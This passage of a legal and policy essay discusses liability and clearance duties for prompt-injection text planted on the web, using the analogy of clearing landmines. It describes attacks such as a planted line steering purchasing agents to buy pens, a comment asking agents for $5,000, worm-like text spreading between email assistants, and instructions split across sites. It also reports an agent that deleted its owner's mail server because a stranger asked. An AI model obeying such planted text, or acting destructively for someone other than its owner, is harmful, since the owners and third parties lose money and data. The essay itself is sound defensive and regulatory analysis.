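*AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, describes an "accountability gap". If a hijacked agent commits a financial crime, the law has not settled how to divide liability between the agent's operator, the model's provider and the website's owner. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds to this list the suppliers of the agent's software and tools, and the employee who approves its actions. It reports that no legal regime yet divides responsibility among these parties and that no court has ruled on an agent's act as such.

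*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server because someone else asked it to. The person who asked is an obvious candidate for blame, but the owner had not set access controls, the software's developers had given the agent unrestricted access, and the model's provider had trained a model that was vulnerable to this kind of pressure.

Existing law still settles some of the simpler questions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* considers a firm bound by an order that its agent places within the scope of its task. If the planted instruction had sent the agent to an innocent pen seller, the firm might have to pay the seller and then make a claim against whoever planted the instruction. A supplier that planted the instruction itself could hardly insist on payment.

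The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers are liable without proof of fault if a defective product injures someone, damages property or destroys data. If an agent obeyed a planted instruction and deleted a family's photographs, the family could claim compensation from the developer, provided a court found the agent defective. The developer couldn't reduce its liability by blaming whoever planted the instruction, though it could try to recover the money from them afterwards.

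The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or data that people use for professional purposes, so the firm couldn't use it to claim for the pens. A person whose agent sent $5,000 to a stranger probably couldn't either, even though people most fear this kind of loss from a purchasing agent.

The EU AI Act is no more help to the firm. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, and that the EU has delayed those duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. They do not cover an agent that buys paper. Once the duties apply, providers must make high-risk systems resilient against outsiders who exploit their weaknesses. Organisations that use these systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign someone to oversee the system and keep its logs, but they have no express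 duty to guard it against hijacking.

The law therefore leaves room to divide the work more clearly. Developers should test their agents against attackers who adapt, publish their test methods, keep fixing the models people still use, and make the safest settings the default. OpenAI advises users to keep agents logged out where possible, check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions. This is good advice, but someone who asks an agent to deal with their email is using it much as its maker intended, and shouldn't bear the loss for that alone.

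Operators should limit what an agent can spend or delete, require approval for anything expensive, and clear its memory when they find a planted note. *Acting with AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a hypothetical agent that publishes an attack on someone's reputation. The developer or the business that deployed the agent may be primarily liable if the agent could publish such claims without detailed permissions or review. For approval to be meaningful, the system must give employees useful information about the order. Otherwise, an employee who clicks "yes" fifty times a day takes the blame for the system's failure.

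The operator's other main duty is to keep good records. Srinivasan (2026) argues that without a log of what agents passed to each other, a claimant would find it nearly impossible to prove which one caused the harm. The same log helps with clearance, so agents that resist planted text could become the best way to find it. For example, if the firm's program blocks an order for pens, the log can show which page the agent had just read, and the firm can report that page to the supplier.

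### Text that is in many places or in none

Unlike a mine, a planted instruction can be copied, so deleting it in one place may leave hundreds of copies elsewhere. But agents read some copies more often than others. If the supplier's live page gets 6,000 readings a month and three archived copies get ten each, deleting the instruction from the live page prevents 99.5% of the readings. Whoever holds a remaining copy can still have a duty to deal with it.

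Text that agents pass on is harder to contain. Franklin and colleagues cite research in which self-replicating text in emails spread between connected assistants and leaked data from them. Like Conficker, such text can return to an agent that its owner has already cleaned. If each affected agent would pass it to $R$ others, and a share $s$ of agents resist it, the text keeps spreading while

$$R(1-s) > 1$$

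If each compromised agent would pass an instruction to three others on average when none resist ($R = 3$), the instruction dies out once more than two-thirds of agents resist it. As with vaccination, resistant agents also protect the others, which is another advantage of making agents resistant.

Franklin and colleagues also describe an attack that would have no single location. An attacker could divide an instruction into harmless-looking parts, place them on separate sites, and rely on a group of agents to combine them. None of the site owners would have anything to find or delete. The researchers call this threat more hypothetical than the others, but if it works, a duty based on control of the place can't deal with it, because only the people running the agents could see the parts being combined.

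### No end of hostilities

Protocol V's clearance duty begins only after active hostilities end, partly because nobody should have to dig up shells under fire. That reason doesn't apply to a site owner, who can safely delete a comment at any time. But the end of hostilities also sets a date from which to judge whether clearance is late, and a duty to clear adversarial text would need a different starting date.

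Three possible starting points are when someone who has found the text gives notice of it, when the site is abandoned, and when the planter's purpose in writing the text ends. They give very different results in the cases below.

| Case | Notice | Abandonment | End of purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A security tester's harmless line in a product review | Unlikely, since it causes no complaints | Far too late | The day the test ends |
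| A stranger's comment asking agents for $5,000 | Works once somebody sees it | Never, if the site stays busy | Never, since the stranger still wants money |
| A site owner's hidden text against scrapers | Adds little, since the owner already knows | Only after years of neglect | No clear date |
| An employer's line in a job advertisement | Works if an applicant reports it | Only if the job board closes | The day the employer fills the job |

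Planters' duty to clear their text should start when its purpose ends, because they know when they no longer need it. Site owners with a continuing purpose could set a date, perhaps a year ahead, and remove the text then unless they decide to renew it. If someone else planted the text, the duty of the party in control should instead start when it receives notice, as long as regular searches supplement that notice.

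Abandonment is a poor starting point for assigning the duty to clear instructions because it is hard to recognise. A recipe page may go unedited for six years because it needs no changes. Abandonment is more useful for deciding when the duty should pass to the hosting company, for example after the owner has left two messages unanswered for 30 days. The company would still need a reason under its own terms to act, because silence doesn't prove that the owner has gone.

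Clearing text also never finishes. Croatia could complete its clearance because nobody was laying new mines there. On the web, if people plant $\lambda$ instructions a month and each lasts $T$ months on average, the number in place settles at

$$N = \lambda \times T$$

If people plant 100 instructions a month and each lasts ten months on average, 1,000 are in place at any time. Cutting the average life to five months would halve that number, even if people kept planting at the same rate. A target for how long instructions last would therefore make more sense than a deadline for removing them all.

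### Lawful speech and small losses

People often have a right to leave text on their own websites, unlike a shell in someone else's field. In the United States, the First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to order the removal of lawful speech because of its content. European human rights law allows more restrictions, but they must be proportionate. Neither protects fraud, so a false claim that gets an agent to send $5,000 is a much easier case for removal than a site owner's hidden protest against scrapers.

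In 2001, an American appeals court held that computer code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. A law against text that makes agents spend money could rely on similar reasoning. The comparison is imperfect because a program does much the same thing on every suitable computer, while most planted text has no effect on most models.

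The comparison also fails for ordinary persuasion. Franklin and colleagues include confident phrases such as "the industry-standard solution" among the ways to bias an agent's conclusions, but advertisers have used such phrases for decades. A duty to remove everything that might sway an agent would cover a large part of the commercial web.

They propose that regulation distinguish active traps from content an agent misunderstands because of its own limitations. This distinction is sensible. If an agent mistakes a joke in a restaurant review for an order, its developer and operator should deal with the problem. If someone hides an order in the review, that person and the site have duties too. But the distinction can't settle every case, because text meant to thwart scrapers is an active trap with a lawful purpose.

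The loss from most planted text is also tiny compared with the harm that justifies the mine treaties, but small losses add up. At 200 readings a day and a success rate of 0.6%, the line about pens costs firms $4,380 a year, about 33 times the average cost of cleaning a site. If better models cut the success rate to 0.06%, the annual loss would fall to $438 even if nobody changed the page.

A reasonable threshold would depend on what the text tries to make an agent do. Site owners should have to remove any text they find that tries to make agents spend money, delete files or reveal private information, or that gives false information on which someone's safety depends. They could let the people who run the agents deal with text that only spoils a summary. A line in a CV that tells screening software to praise the candidate would fall below this threshold, although it might keep another applicant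 from getting the job. The employer is better placed than the job board to prevent that, because it chose to use the software and sees all the applications.

### Which differences defeat a duty

A difference between explosive remnants and adversarial instructions rules out a duty if it means that nobody could carry the duty out, or that doing so would cause more harm than it prevents. Copying rules out any promise to remove an instruction from the whole internet, because nobody can find every private copy, but it doesn't excuse the supplier from cleaning its own page. Splitting an instruction across several sites would rule out the site owners' duty altogether if the technique ever became practical.

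Free speech protections rule out compulsory removal of much of the text that site owners write to defend themselves, though a hosting company can still forbid such text and a state can still punish fraud. Most losses are too small to justify the most intrusive measures, such as letting officials search a firm's agent memory for a note about pens. But small losses don't justify refusing to delete a line that takes a minute to remove.

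The missing end of hostilities changes when a duty starts and rules out a final completion date, but it doesn't defeat the duty itself.

The agent's part in the harm mainly changes who should act first. Developers and operators should not wait for site owners, because they can reduce the danger across the whole web before anyone has found the planted text. Site owners have reason to remove planted instructions only until every agent in use reliably ignores them. At present some agents still obey, and the people who run the weakest agents are the least likely to replace them.
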